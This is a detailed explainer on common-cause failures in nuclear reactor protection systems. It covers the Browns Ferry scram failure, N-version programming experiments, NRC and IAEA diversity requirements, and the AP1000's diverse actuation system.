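At Browns Ferry Unit 3, the shared fault was in the plumbing, where no signal could correct it. On 28 June 1980, during a routine shutdown of the boiling water reactor, the operators reduced power to about 35% and pressed the two scram buttons. All 185 rods should have gone in within seconds. According to NRC's *Failure of 76 of 185 Control Rods to Fully Insert* (1980), 76 of them stopped short, all on the east side of the core. A second manual scram left 59 rods partly out, and a third left 47. An automatic scram inserted the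 rest about 15 minutes after the first attempt.

Each rod had its own drive, but the drives discharged their displaced water into shared pipes. About half of the drives emptied into pipes on the east side of the building and the rest into pipes on the west.

Water already in the east pipes stopped the rods. Investigators never saw this water, but Lanik (1981) inferred it from the timing in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, a paper from the NRC office that studies operating events. After earlier scrams, water had taken 42 to 54 seconds to run through the pipes and trip a level switch in a small tank at the end. This time it took 19 seconds, which suggests that the east pipes were already nearly full. The later attempts fit this explanation. Before the second scram, the pipes drained for 93 seconds at about 11.6 gallons a minute, which made room for about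 18 gallons, and the rods moved about as far as that space would allow.

Four redundant float switches in the small tank were supposed to scram the reactor before the discharge pipes filled too far. But the east pipes drained into the tank through about 150 feet of narrow, almost level pipe, and the tank emptied faster than water could arrive. The discharge pipes could therefore fill while the tank stayed nearly empty. All four switches would correctly register the low level in the tank, as would any others added there.

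Operators saw that every scram valve on the east side had opened, so the command had reached the equipment. A second protection system, however different its sensors and electronics, would only have signaled the same valves to open again. The remedies were to drain the pipes, which the crew did between attempts, or to stop the reaction by some means other than the rods. Boiling water reactors have pumps that inject a boron solution for this purpose, and the NRC told plants to define when operators should use them.

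Nobody knows why the water was there. The most likely explanation is a blocked vent or drain line, but the investigators did not find a blockage. The follow-up study also found a second way for the same pipes to fill. If the compressed air that holds the scram valves shut loses only some of its pressure, many valves could open slightly and leak. Lanik estimated that up to 370 gallons a minute could flow into the pipes, which hold about 600 gallons, without noticeably moving the rods. A partial loss of air pressure could thus have disabled every rod in under two minutes, yet nobody regarded the air supply as essential to safety. The NRC ordered plants to add an automatic scram on low air pressure. The NRC's *BWR Scram Discharge Volume Systems* describes the longer-term changes, which included better connections between the pipes and the tank, and level sensors of more than one type.

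The Reactor Safety Study, the best-known American risk assessment of the 1970s, put the odds of blocked discharge pipes interfering with a shutdown below one in 10 million, as Lochbaum notes in *Mystery Plug*. American boiling water reactors had probably performed a few thousand scrams by 1980, so if the estimate had been right, such a blockage should almost certainly not have happened.

### Separately written programs

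For a defect in software that every channel runs on the same inputs, β is close to 1.

An obvious safeguard is to give each channel a different program. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority result. If the programs fail independently, even two poor versions should almost never be wrong together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

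Programmers at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version passed an acceptance test of 200 cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program.

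Six of the versions never failed, and the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 125 if failures had been independent at the same individual rates. On a couple of inputs, eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but only "for the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment", in a passage that Ganssle, an embedded-systems engineer, quotes on his blog.

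Using several versions still helped. Based on the published counts, a two-out-of-three vote among versions picked at random would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for an average single version, a 19-fold improvement. If failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold, so anyone who assumed independence would have overestimated the benefit by a factor of more than 30.

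The experiment annoyed some supporters of N-version programming, notably Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped invent it. They argued that the problem was too small and that the students' development process was not rigorous enough. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused their critics of making inaccurate statements about the work and stressed that they had tested one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. They seem right on that point. A single counterexample is enough to show that separate development does not guarantee independence, but it cannot show how large the dependence will be in a carefully engineered reactor system.

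Later studies of the same programs and of others support this result. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to individual mistakes. Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, several had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but loses precision in a computer when the angles are small. In other cases, unrelated mistakes caused failures on the same inputs. The analysis suggested that small changes to the development process, such as using different programming languages, would have made little difference. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, tested 20 versions of a larger aerospace program, written by 60 programmers at four universities,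 and again found dependent failures.

### Why programs fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 how programs can fail together even if their authors never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program gets it wrong. The average of θ over all the inputs the program will meet is p, the failure probability of a typical version. Two separately written versions both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over the inputs gives

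P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be p² alone. The extra term, the variance of θ, measures how much the difficulty varies from one input to another. A variance cannot be negative, so on average two separately written versions fail together at least as often as independent ones would, and more often unless every input is equally hard.

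Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version gets a hard one wrong a tenth of the time, and the rest cause no trouble. A single version fails on 1 input in 1,000. Independence predicts that two versions fail together on 1 in a million, but the true figure is

0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Once the first version has failed, the input is certainly a hard one, and the second version has a 10% chance of failing too. This is the partly dependent backup from the beta-factor example, produced by teams that had no contact at all.

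Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the argument in 1989 to versions written by different methods. If methods A and B have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, the result becomes

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two programs built in deliberately different ways could in principle fail together less often than independent programs would. In the example above, if the 1% of inputs that are hard for B include none of those that are hard for A, the two never fail together. If a tenth of the hard inputs overlap, they fail together on 1 in 100,000 inputs.

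A reactor's backup should be unlikely to fail under the same plant conditions as the main system. Having a second team write code from the same document may not achieve that. If the document is wrong about some condition, every program that follows it correctly will be wrong there too, so θ is 1 for both methods. A backup that measures a different quantity, or works on a different principle, is more likely to keep the covariance low.

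Nobody can measure θ for a real protection system. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliabilities such systems need. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below p takes roughly 3/p tests, all of them successful. Supporting the figure of 5 in 10 million for a system with an independent backup would therefore take about six million realistic demands without a failure.

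Cost also used to limit the number of versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models now write code cheaply. The lower cost does not remove the covariance between the versions' failures, because programs from one model, or from several models trained on similar material, may well fail on the same inputs.

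NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (Branch Technical Position 7-19, 2024) accepts that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these software failures are. Reviewers therefore start by assuming that the failure has happened, and then ask what would still protect the plant.

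## What do the rules require?

NRC policy, which is not law, requires reviewers to assume that the digital system has failed. American requirements exist at three levels. Regulations bind plant owners, who need formal permission to depart from them. The commissioners who head the NRC set policy by approving, editing or rejecting staff papers, and the staff apply it when they review an application. Guidance documents such as Branch Technical Position 7-19 set out what individual reviewers should check.

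An applicant does not have to follow guidance, but it must identify where its design differs and explain how the design still meets the regulations. According to NRC's *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the current version is for staff use and imposes no requirements on existing plants. It probably has more influence in practice than that suggests, since an applicant that follows it has much less to justify.

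### The design criteria and the manual switch

In early 1969 the AEC asked reactor manufacturers to search their designs for common-cause failures. Two years later it issued the General Design Criteria, now Appendix A to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. The introduction states that the criteria are incomplete. It instructs applicants to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in their protection systems but does not explain what to do about them.

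Criterion 22, which comes closest to an answer, requires designers to ensure that accidents, natural events, maintenance and testing do not defeat the redundant channels, and to use diversity "to the extent practical". That phrase leaves a lot to judgement. For example, the designer of a plant like the US-APWR could argue that two kinds of measurement in each train provide enough diversity, even though the same make of computer processes both.

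Criterion 24 limits the connections between the protection system and the systems that run the plant from day to day. If the two share a component and it fails, the remaining equipment must still meet all the requirements for a protection system. This separation was easier to achieve when each function had its own cabinet of relays.

Criterion 26 requires two independent systems for controlling reactivity, based on different principles. One must use control rods. In a pressurised water reactor, the other is normally boron dissolved in the cooling water. The boron system only has to keep up with planned changes in power, and one of the two systems must be able to hold the reactor shut down when it is cold. Boron takes minutes to act, so a plant could satisfy criterion 26 and still have only one way to stop the chain reaction within seconds.

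*Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), a paper to the commissioners from the NRC's most senior staff official, traces the legal requirement for manual switches to 10 CFR 50.55a(h), which makes two IEEE standards binding. Under clause 4.17 of the older standard, IEEE 279, operators must be able to start each protective action by hand at the system level. No single failure may prevent the action from starting, and the manual path should depend on as little equipment as possible.

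The newer standard, IEEE 603, governs applications filed since May 1999. Its clause 6.2.1 requires manual controls in the control room that start each automatic action one division at a time, with few separate steps and a minimum of equipment. The next clauses cover actions the designer has chosen not to automate and the controls operators need to keep the plant safe afterwards.

These standards treat the switches as part of the safety system, so the switches must be of the same quality as the rest of it. However, the standards do not expressly require the switches to work when a software defect has disabled every channel. A "single failure" here means a random fault in one component and any failures it causes. A designer can follow the IEEE clauses and still leave the crew without working switches after a software failure. In the US-APWR, for example, the emergency cooling switches send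 their commands through the protection system's controllers.

### The 1984 rule on failed scrams

The NRC made some diverse equipment mandatory in June 1984, sixteen months after both breakers stuck at Salem. The regulation, 10 CFR 50.62, covers an "anticipated transient without scram", a fairly ordinary upset, such as a loss of feedwater, in which the control rods fail to go in. The required equipment depends on the type of reactor.

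| Reactor | Required equipment | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water, Westinghouse | Automatic start of emergency feedwater and automatic shutdown of the turbine | Keeps water in the steam generators, so that they go on removing heat |
| Pressurised water, Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox | The same, plus a separate scram system | Cuts the power that holds up the rods |
| Boiling water | Alternate rod injection, with its own valves to vent the scram air | Drives the rods in if the normal pilot valves do not act |
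| Boiling water | Boron injection, equivalent to 86 gallons a minute of 13% solution in a large reactor | Stops the chain reaction without the rods |
| Boiling water | Automatic trip of the recirculation pumps | Slows the flow, so that more steam forms in the core and the power drops |

The NRC did not require Westinghouse plants to install the separate scram system that its task force had proposed after Salem. It judged that these reactors could better withstand the rise in pressure, so the extra safety did not justify the cost.

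The rule requires the backup to differ from the protection system only from the sensor output onwards, so both may read the same instruments. The backup does not have to be safety-related, and the NRC issued separate quality guidance for it in 1985. The rule has more requirements for boiling water reactors, which seems sensible after Browns Ferry, where a second way of driving in the rods would not have been enough.

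The rule does not cover emergency core cooling, because the NRC wrote it to deal with control rods that fail to go in. The NRC was not considering a single defect that could disable both the scram and the emergency pumps, as a fault in a modern digital system might. An owner that replaces its protection system can count the 1984 equipment as part of its defence only if that equipment responds to the same events and the same defect cannot disable both it and the new system. NRC reviewers are supposed to check both conditions.

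### How the 1993 policy lost its hardwired switches

By the early 1990s manufacturers were designing reactors with digital protection systems throughout, and no regulation adequately covered the risk of a shared software defect. In June 1992 the NRC staff first proposed that every new plant have a backup, containing no software, that would let operators start critical safety functions by hand and see the most important measurements. The staff had found a consensus among software experts that all safety-critical programs, including those in hospitals and aircraft, needed this kind of backup because the reliability of even very good software was hard to quantify. The electricity industry's own specification for new reactors also included hardwired manual controls.

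The NRC staff relaxed their proposal after manufacturers, utilities and the agency's advisory committee commented on it. Their final version, SECY-93-087, dated April 1993 (attached to an email from Ward, 2010, *2010-10-01 Request for Clarifying Conf Call*), accepted simple digital equipment in the backup if it was dedicated to the job and different from the main system. The staff still wanted the control-room switches and displays to be safety-grade, an older term for safety-related. They also wanted them hardwired "to the lowest practical level", which meant connecting the wires beyond the last piece of safety software, close to the pumps and valves. They reasoned that a crew facing a failed computer system needs unambiguous information and should not have to leave the control room to act on it.

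The commissioners replied in July, and NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* reproduces their decision. They regarded a common-cause failure of the digital system as "beyond design basis", meaning too unlikely to count among the accidents a plant must formally withstand. They therefore let applicants analyse it with realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions. They removed the requirement for safety-grade controls because the staff had already agreed that a system without that status could serve as the diverse backup. They also found the detailed instructions, including "shall be hardwired", too prescriptive, and kept them only as general guidance for the staff to apply case by case.

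NRC policy has not required these backup controls to be hardwired or safety-grade since July 1993. People often report the opposite, partly because the memorandum leaves the words "safety grade" in the staff's fourth point and removes the requirement only in an explanation further down the page.

The manual switches that the IEEE standards require must still be safety-grade, because the commissioners cannot cancel a regulation in a policy memorandum. The policy also requires diversity, so an applicant can install either two sets of manual controls or one set that is both safety-grade and diverse. The single set is probably easier to defend in a review.

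### The four points since 2023

The 1993 policy had one rigid feature. If a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a diverse means of protection, however small the resulting risk. In 2022 the staff asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk calculations as well. The commissioners agreed in May 2023, with some edits, and Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, sent the new text to the staff in July. In plain words, its four points are these:

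1. The applicant must assess whether the plant as a whole has enough protection against a common-cause failure of the digital system. The effort should match the system's importance to risk.
2. The applicant must analyse each failure that it assumes, using realistic calculations for every event in the plant's safety analysis, a risk-based method, or both.
3. The applicant must show that it can prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that the failure adds little risk. Otherwise it must provide a diverse means of protection, which may be automatic or manual and need not be safety-related.
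4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls that the same failure is unlikely to disable, so that operators can start critical safety functions at the system level and see the measurements they need. The applicant may propose a different approach if the plant's design has a "commensurate level of safety".

Revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19 (May 2024) turns these points into a procedure for reviewers. Reviewers first sort equipment by its importance to safety. The reactor trip system and the system that starts emergency cooling generally need the full assessment. The control room chiller is also safety-related, but it gets a less rigorous review because operators could control the temperature in other ways or shut the plant down.

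The reviewers then ask whether the applicant can rule out a common-cause failure. One way is to build two different technologies into the digital system, each able to do the whole job. The two must not share power supplies or memory, or engineering and maintenance tools whose failure could affect both. Another way is exhaustive testing, which the guidance defines as testing every possible combination of inputs in every possible sequence. A device with 20 on-off inputs has about a million combinations, and about a trillion sequences of two combinations.

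If the failure remains possible, the applicant works out what would happen to the plant. For the leak in the first section, this means analyzing the accident with all four digital trains failed. In a realistic analysis, the reactor starts from normal conditions, everything unaffected by the defect works, and no second accident happens at the same time. For events expected during the life of a plant, the release must not exceed 10% of the dose guideline and the cooling circuit must remain intact. For rarer accidents, the release may reach the full guideline, but the failure must not breach the cooling circuit or the containment.

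Reviewers must also consider a digital system that acts when it should not. According to the guidance, a total failure may not be the worst case. If only one train of emergency cooling starts but the displays show that all of them did, the crew may take longer to notice the problem than if nothing had started. But reviewers treat a false start as a separate accident and do not assume that another accident happens at the same time.

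### How much risk is too much?

An applicant that takes the risk-based route has to estimate how much the digital failure adds to the yearly chance of core damage. The increase counts as insignificant if it is below one in a million per year, and if the added chance of a large early release is below one in 10 million. The usual approach is to give the digital failure a probability of 1:

Increase in core damage per year ≈ f × q

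Here f is how often per year the plant needs the safety function, and q is the chance that everything else fails too, including the crew. Suppose a leak requires emergency cooling once in 1,000 years, and the backup and the crew together fail once in 100 attempts. The result is 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times the threshold. To get below the threshold, the backup and the crew together would have to fail less than once in 1,000 attempts.

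Now suppose that the owner could claim that the digital system fails only once in 10,000 demands. Without any backup at all, the result would be

0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001

or one in 10 million per year, comfortably below the threshold. The need for a backup would then rest on a number that nobody can measure. Dorman told the commissioners that experience was too limited to support such numbers, and that the staff could not approve claims that good design had made a failure of the most important systems less likely.

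The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the American industry, objected to the assumption that failure is certain. According to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, it argued that the assumption could skew the results, especially when analysts combined it with pessimistic assumptions about fires. The staff disagreed, though Revision 9 does allow a "conservative value less than 1" if the applicant can justify it. The staff seem right to be wary, because even a modest claim would take many failure-free tests to support. If reviewers allow the exception too readily, it may matter more than the rule.

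Once an applicant has shown that a failure adds little risk, the staff accept ordinary design and checking as sufficient. This relaxes the 1993 policy, because the applicant may not need a separate automatic backup. The fourth point, on controls and displays in the control room, still applies.

### The fight over the fourth point

The industry wanted risk calculations to apply to the control-room switches too, but the staff refused. Dorman reasoned that if the digital system fails and the control room has no independent displays and controls, the operators cannot control the critical safety functions by hand. He added that the fourth point only explained how to apply the IEEE clauses, so an applicant who wanted to depart from it would need an exemption or an approved alternative under the regulations. The staff would tell the commissioners before deciding on such a request.

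The commissioners went further than their staff had asked. NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* shows that they inserted "risk-informed" before "critical safety functions", so that an applicant may use risk analysis to choose which functions the switches must cover. They also added the sentence that allows a different approach. In NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development* (2023), slides for a public meeting, the staff noted that the added sentence made new guidance necessary.

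Under Revision 9, an applicant that follows the fourth point in the normal way has to satisfy six conditions:

- Operators can feasibly and reliably carry out the manual actions, which the applicant demonstrates by a formal human-factors process.
- The control room has at least the displays and controls that operators need to start the critical safety functions and follow their progress.
- The plant has procedures for the actions and trains its operators in them.
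- Each control starts a whole system or division from the main control room.
- Any equipment that is not safety-related is good enough for the conditions.
- A common-cause failure that disables the digital system does not disable the controls and displays.

An applicant with a different approach should generally still meet the conditions on feasibility, training, quality and diversity, wherever its equipment is, so the alternative mostly relaxes the conditions on what must be in the main control room and how much each switch must do. A reviewer can accept a larger departure if the applicant justifies it. But Revision 9 notes that the new policy leaves the IEEE requirements in force, so an applicant that wanted no manual controls would presumably still need an exemption.

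The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *SECY-22-0076, "Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures"* (2022), a letter from the NRC's panel of independent experts, supported the risk-based method but raised a concern about hardwiring. The staff's new text left out the old paragraphs on where the wires should go, and the committee feared that readers would take this as a repeal. It listed manual backups "not dependent on software" among the important principles of digital design. The staff confirmed that anything the new policy did not change would still apply. Veil's memo repeats this, but its example is the 1993 decision that the controls do not have to be hardwired. The 1993 decision also included the preference for hardwiring that the committee had wanted to preserve.

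### The international standard

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, publishes its design requirements in *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants: Design*, last revised in 2016. The requirements bind the agency's own projects and those it assists. Otherwise, each country decides how much of them to adopt into national law.

The IAEA's requirements for stopping the chain reaction are stricter than the American criteria. A reactor must have at least two diverse and independent shutdown systems, and at least one must be able to keep the reactor shut down without the others. The protection system must be able to override unsafe actions by the control system, and its design must not stop operators from taking correct action in an accident.

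The IAEA requires a diverse means of protection when a computer performs an essential safety function and the designer cannot demonstrate the necessary reliability with high confidence. The American policy instead lets an NRC applicant avoid a diverse backup by showing that a failure would add little risk. If testing cannot demonstrate very high software reliability, the IAEA's wording should lead to a diverse backup for any system on which a plant depends heavily. Britain's regulator has gone further and pressed for a backup without computers.

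The IAEA requires a control room from which operators can keep the plant safe, and enough automation that operators do not have to act for a justified period. Its requirements have no direct equivalent of the NRC's fourth point. They do not separately require system-level switches that would survive a failure of the digital system, and they do not require hardwired backups.

### Where things stand in late 2026

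The NRC published Part 53, a third way to license a reactor, on 30 March 2026 (NRC, 2026, in a later correction), and Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* gives 29 April as the date it took effect. Lawyers at Morgan Lewis describe the new part as less prescriptive than the existing ones and better suited to reactors that do not use ordinary water for cooling. The firm's *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that Part 53 is optional and leaves the older routes, Parts 50 and 52, in place, so existing plants can continue under the rules described above.

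The four points should still apply to an applicant that chooses Part 53, because in 2023 the commissioners directed that the policy apply whichever licensing route a company uses. The review procedure may differ, because Branch Technical Position 7-19 is part of the NRC's review plan for water-cooled reactors, and the staff have separate guidance for other designs.

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale, so Revision 9 may not last long in its present form. The order set deadlines of nine months for proposed rules and 18 months for final ones, which makes the final rules due by 23 November 2026. Nucleation Capital's *Nuclear AI, Key to Implementing Part 53's Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC has proposed rules that would extend Part 53's approach to Parts 50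 and 52. Nucleation Capital invests in the industry and has an interest in presenting reform as well advanced. Proposed rules do not relieve owners of any duty until the NRC adopts them.

The NRC is also changing how it treats reactors that need little from their operators. Under Part 50, a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. The NRC's October 2024 proposal for Part 53 described a class of plants that could get through an accident without any human action. Their owners could train and qualify operators under a general licence, so each operator would not need an individual licence from the NRC. Hogan Lovells also describes a proposal, issued alongside the final Part 53, to let applicants reuse design approvals and tests from the Departments of Energy and War. Nucleation Capital's *NRC Unveils Final Part 53* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying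 that the agency is working on a licensing framework for microreactors, which are small enough that some developers hope to run them remotely.

The fourth point fits such a plant badly. Dorman acknowledged that the policy assumes a main control room, and promised to go back to the commissioners if the policy did not apply to a design. The alternative that the commissioners added in 2023 gives a developer another way to comply, so it could propose a control centre hundreds of miles away, or a reactor that shuts down and cools itself with no one watching. But it would still struggle to meet the diversity condition if the remote operators' commands had to pass through the same digital system that they were supposed to back up.

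## How does a diverse actuation system work?

A diverse actuation system is a second, smaller protection system that can trip the reactor and start some of the emergency equipment if the digital protection system fails. In the AP1000, one such system provides both the diverse means of protection and the independent control-room switches that NRC policy specifies.

*AP1000 Instrumentation and Control Defense-in-Depth and Diversity Report* (Ewald, Stiffler and Peasley, 2010) describes the AP1000's diverse actuation system as an enhanced version of the equipment that Westinghouse's older plants use to cope with a failed scram. The 1984 rule required only that those plants start emergency feedwater and shut down the turbine automatically. The AP1000's system also has its own way of dropping the control rods.

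### What the backup can start

The *AP1000 Design Control Document* lists four groups of automatic actions:

| Automatic action | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Trip the reactor and the turbine | Low water in a steam generator, low water in the pressuriser, or high temperature in the pipe carrying hot water from the core |
| Start natural circulation through the heat exchanger, and route condensed steam back to its tank | Low water in a steam generator, or high temperature in the same pipe |
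| Open the make-up tanks and stop the reactor coolant pumps | Low water in a steam generator or in the pressuriser |
| Close selected pipes through the containment wall and start cooling the containment shell | High temperature in the containment |

Operators can also start all of these by hand. They account for five of the thirteen manual functions, because the list counts closing the pipes and cooling the shell separately. The other eight have no automatic backup:

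- Depressurisation, which counts as four functions because the crew starts each stage separately.
- Gravity flow from the large tank into the core.
- Recirculation, which lets water that has collected in the containment flow back to the core.
- Draining the large tank into the containment, which surrounds the reactor vessel with water.
- Hydrogen igniters, which burn off hydrogen from damaged fuel before enough builds up to explode.

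If the cooling circuit leaks and all four divisions of the protection system have failed, the backup automatically trips the reactor and opens the make-up tanks. When the tanks run low, the operators have to open the depressurisation valves and start the gravity flow by hand, in the right order. The protection system's software would normally handle that sequence.

Westinghouse had good reason to leave these steps to operators, because a mistaken depressurisation would do harm. But this means that a crew that has just lost its main protection system must carry out the most delicate part of the response to a leak.

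### Its own sensors and power

The backup has sixteen instruments that neither the protection system nor the plant control system uses. Four measure water level in the steam generators, and four measure temperature where water leaves the core. The other eight work in pairs to monitor the hot pipes, the pressuriser, the containment and the voltage of the generators that feed the control rod grippers. Some of the instruments serve only the backup's displays. Two cabinets in the annex building hold the processors, and two in the auxiliary building hold the instrument electronics and the controls for the explosive valves. All of this equipment runs on battery-backed power supplies separate from the protection system's.

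The two systems also measure some different things. For example, the protection system trips the reactor on low pressure in the pressuriser, while the backup trips it on low water level there. Using different measurements helps if the designers have misunderstood how one of them behaves in an accident, but the substitute can have weaknesses too. Ewald and colleagues recall that at Three Mile Island in 1979 a relief valve on the pressuriser stuck open, and the level reading looked acceptable while the reactor lost coolant. In a similar leak, the AP1000's backup might get no low-level signal from the pressuriser. A rise in the temperature of the hot pipe would still trip the reactor and start the heat exchanger, but it would not by itself open the make-up tanks, so the crew might have to open them by hand.

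The requirements on the electronics are looser. The backup's circuit boards must differ from the protection system's, but a different design, component type or manufacturer is enough to pass the inspection.

### Where the manual signal joins the chain

The AP1000 has two manual trips, which act on different breakers. The protection system's switch opens the reactor trip breakers. The backup's switch acts further upstream, opening the field breakers on the motor-generator sets that supply current to the grippers. These generators need a small current in their field windings to create a magnetic field. When that current is interrupted, their output voltage collapses and the rods fall.

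This would work even if every reactor trip breaker had seized, and it spares the operator the trip downstairs that Salem's procedures called for.

The backup's manual commands for emergency cooling also take a separate route. A manual command from the protection system's controls passes through much of the same logic as an automatic one, but the backup's switches have dedicated wires that bypass the protection system's cabinets, any multiplexers in the control room (devices that send many signals down one cable) and the backup's own signal processing. IAEA's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), which describes designs from several countries, adds that the crew can also operate the explosive valves from the valves' control cabinet in the auxiliary building.

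The manual controls bypass the backup's own processors, so they do not depend on its automatic part. Even if one of those processors has failed undetected, operators can still use the switches to trip the reactor and open the valves.

The backup's commands are energize-to-actuate, whereas the protection system trips when its trip coils lose power. A false start of the backup is therefore less likely, but a loss of power disables it. This gives the two systems different weaknesses. For example, a fault that wrongly keeps the protection system's trip coils energized would not stop a powered command from the backup from opening the field breakers.

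### Testing it with the power off

An American AP1000 must pass a series of inspections and tests before loading fuel. To test the backup's manual controls, technicians disconnect power to the protection system and any control-room multiplexers, disable the outputs of the backup's signal processing, and then operate the backup's switches. The trip control must open the field breakers, and the controls for the other functions must produce the correct output signals.

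Testing a manual switch with the other equipment off gives stronger evidence of its independence than a wiring diagram, which shows only what the designers intended. The installers might have fed the switch from a power supply inside a protection cabinet, or an engineer might have routed its wire through a relay that one of the backup's processors controls. The switch would still work in an ordinary test, with everything running, and the dependence would appear only when the other equipment was off.

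The field breakers are a better test of the backup than the reactor trip breakers because they have to respond to the backup's own command. Cutting power to the protection system should open the reactor trip breakers anyway, since they trip on loss of voltage, so rods falling into the core would not show that the backup had worked.

The test still leaves some gaps. Losing power is a fairly benign way for a protection system to fail. A system that keeps running and sends wrong commands could interfere with shared equipment in ways this test would not reveal. For functions other than the trip, the technicians check only that a signal appears, not that a valve moves. This is understandable for valves that contain explosive charges, but other tests have to cover the rest of the path to the valve. Because the test takes place before fuel loading, it also cannot detect changes made years later.

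### "Hardwired" describes only half of it

The automatic part of the backup is not strictly hardwired. *Development, Application and Licensing of FPGA Based Safety Systems* (Tuite and Carvajal, 2015) reports that Westinghouse installed the Advanced Logic System as the backup at the first Chinese units, Sanmen 1 and Haiyang 1, in 2014. This system uses field programmable gate arrays, chips whose internal circuits engineers configure after manufacture.

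Tuite and Carvajal, who both work for Westinghouse, stress that the product has no microprocessor and runs no software. That is a fair description of the chip in operation, but engineers specify its circuits in a programming-like language, and software tools convert that specification into the chip's configuration. The IAEA classes these chips as programmable digital technology and puts relays, analogue circuits and simple fixed logic in the hardwired category. Under this classification, the manual switches in the AP1000's backup are hardwired but its automatic logic is not.

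### Failing to act and acting by mistake

The AP1000's automatic backup has two processing subsystems, and both must signal for an action before it happens. Westinghouse connected their outputs in series, so one false signal cannot complete the circuit.

Mitsubishi made the same choice in a draft revision of the *US-APWR Design Control Document*. The two subsystems are in separate rooms so that a fire in one cannot cause an actuation by itself. To use the manual controls, an operator has to turn both a permissive switch and the switch for the function. The permissive switch is some distance from the backup panel, also because of fire. Mitsubishi's acceptance criteria include a check that losing power or removing a circuit module does not cause an actuation.

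Requiring agreement makes a false start rarer and a failure to act more common. Let p be the chance that one subsystem fails to respond when the plant needs it, and s the chance that it is giving a false command at a given moment. If the subsystems fail independently, with p at 1 in 100 and s at 1 in 1,000, the results are roughly:

| Arrangement | Fails to act | Acts by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One subsystem alone | p = 1 in 100 | s = 1 in 1,000 |
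| Either of two | p² = 1 in 10,000 | 2s = 1 in 500 |
| Both of two | 2p = 1 in 50 | s² = 1 in a million |
| Any two of four | 4p³ = 4 in a million | 6s² = 6 in a million |

Because its two subsystems must agree, the backup is about twice as likely to fail on demand as a single subsystem would be. This would be a poor trade-off for a main protection system, but it makes more sense for a backup, which the plant may never need but which could act by mistake on any day. The IAEA suggests that a backup can have a looser target than the protection system for failure on demand but should meet a similar target for false starts. A failed subsystem blocks the automatic vote, but the crew can still use the manual switches.

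Four subsystems perform better in theory, and Mitsubishi seems to have moved to them. The IAEA's account, which cites a later revision of the design, describes four cabinets and a two-out-of-four vote. Identical cabinets share some of their failures, so the real improvement over two subsystems that must agree would be much smaller than the factor of about 5,000 the table implies. If 5% of failures hit all four cabinets together, the vote fails about 5 times in 10,000, which is around 40 times better.

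Maintenance also affects the balance between keeping the backup available and preventing false starts. Technicians at an AP1000 bypass the backup's normal activation while they test it, so that a test signal cannot start anything. The plant presumably has no automatic backup during the test. Under Mitsubishi's draft, operators can put one subsystem into its tripped state, so that the other alone determines whether the backup starts. This keeps the automatic backup working but makes a false start more likely.

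Designers also have to stop the backup from acting too early. Westinghouse chose limits and delays that give the protection system time to act first. The IAEA recommends this partly because it helps operators understand what is happening. However, conditions in the plant get worse before the backup responds, so the designers have to show that it will still respond soon enough.

In the leak described in the first section, Mitsubishi's backup trips the reactor and turbine and shuts off the normal feedwater when the pressure falls. It also starts the emergency feedwater if the water in a steam generator gets low. But it does not start emergency core cooling automatically, so the crew has to start it with the permissive switch and a switch on the backup panel. According to the IAEA, Mitsubishi automated only what the plant needs in the first ten minutes.

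### Priority modules

The current to a reactor's control rods can be cut at several places, so a backup can have its own breaker. Keeping the backup separate is harder for pumps and valves. A plant usually has only one set of emergency valves, and the protection system, the backup and the ordinary control system all have to be able to send commands to them. In many designs, the commands go to a priority module, which selects the one that reaches the pump or valve.

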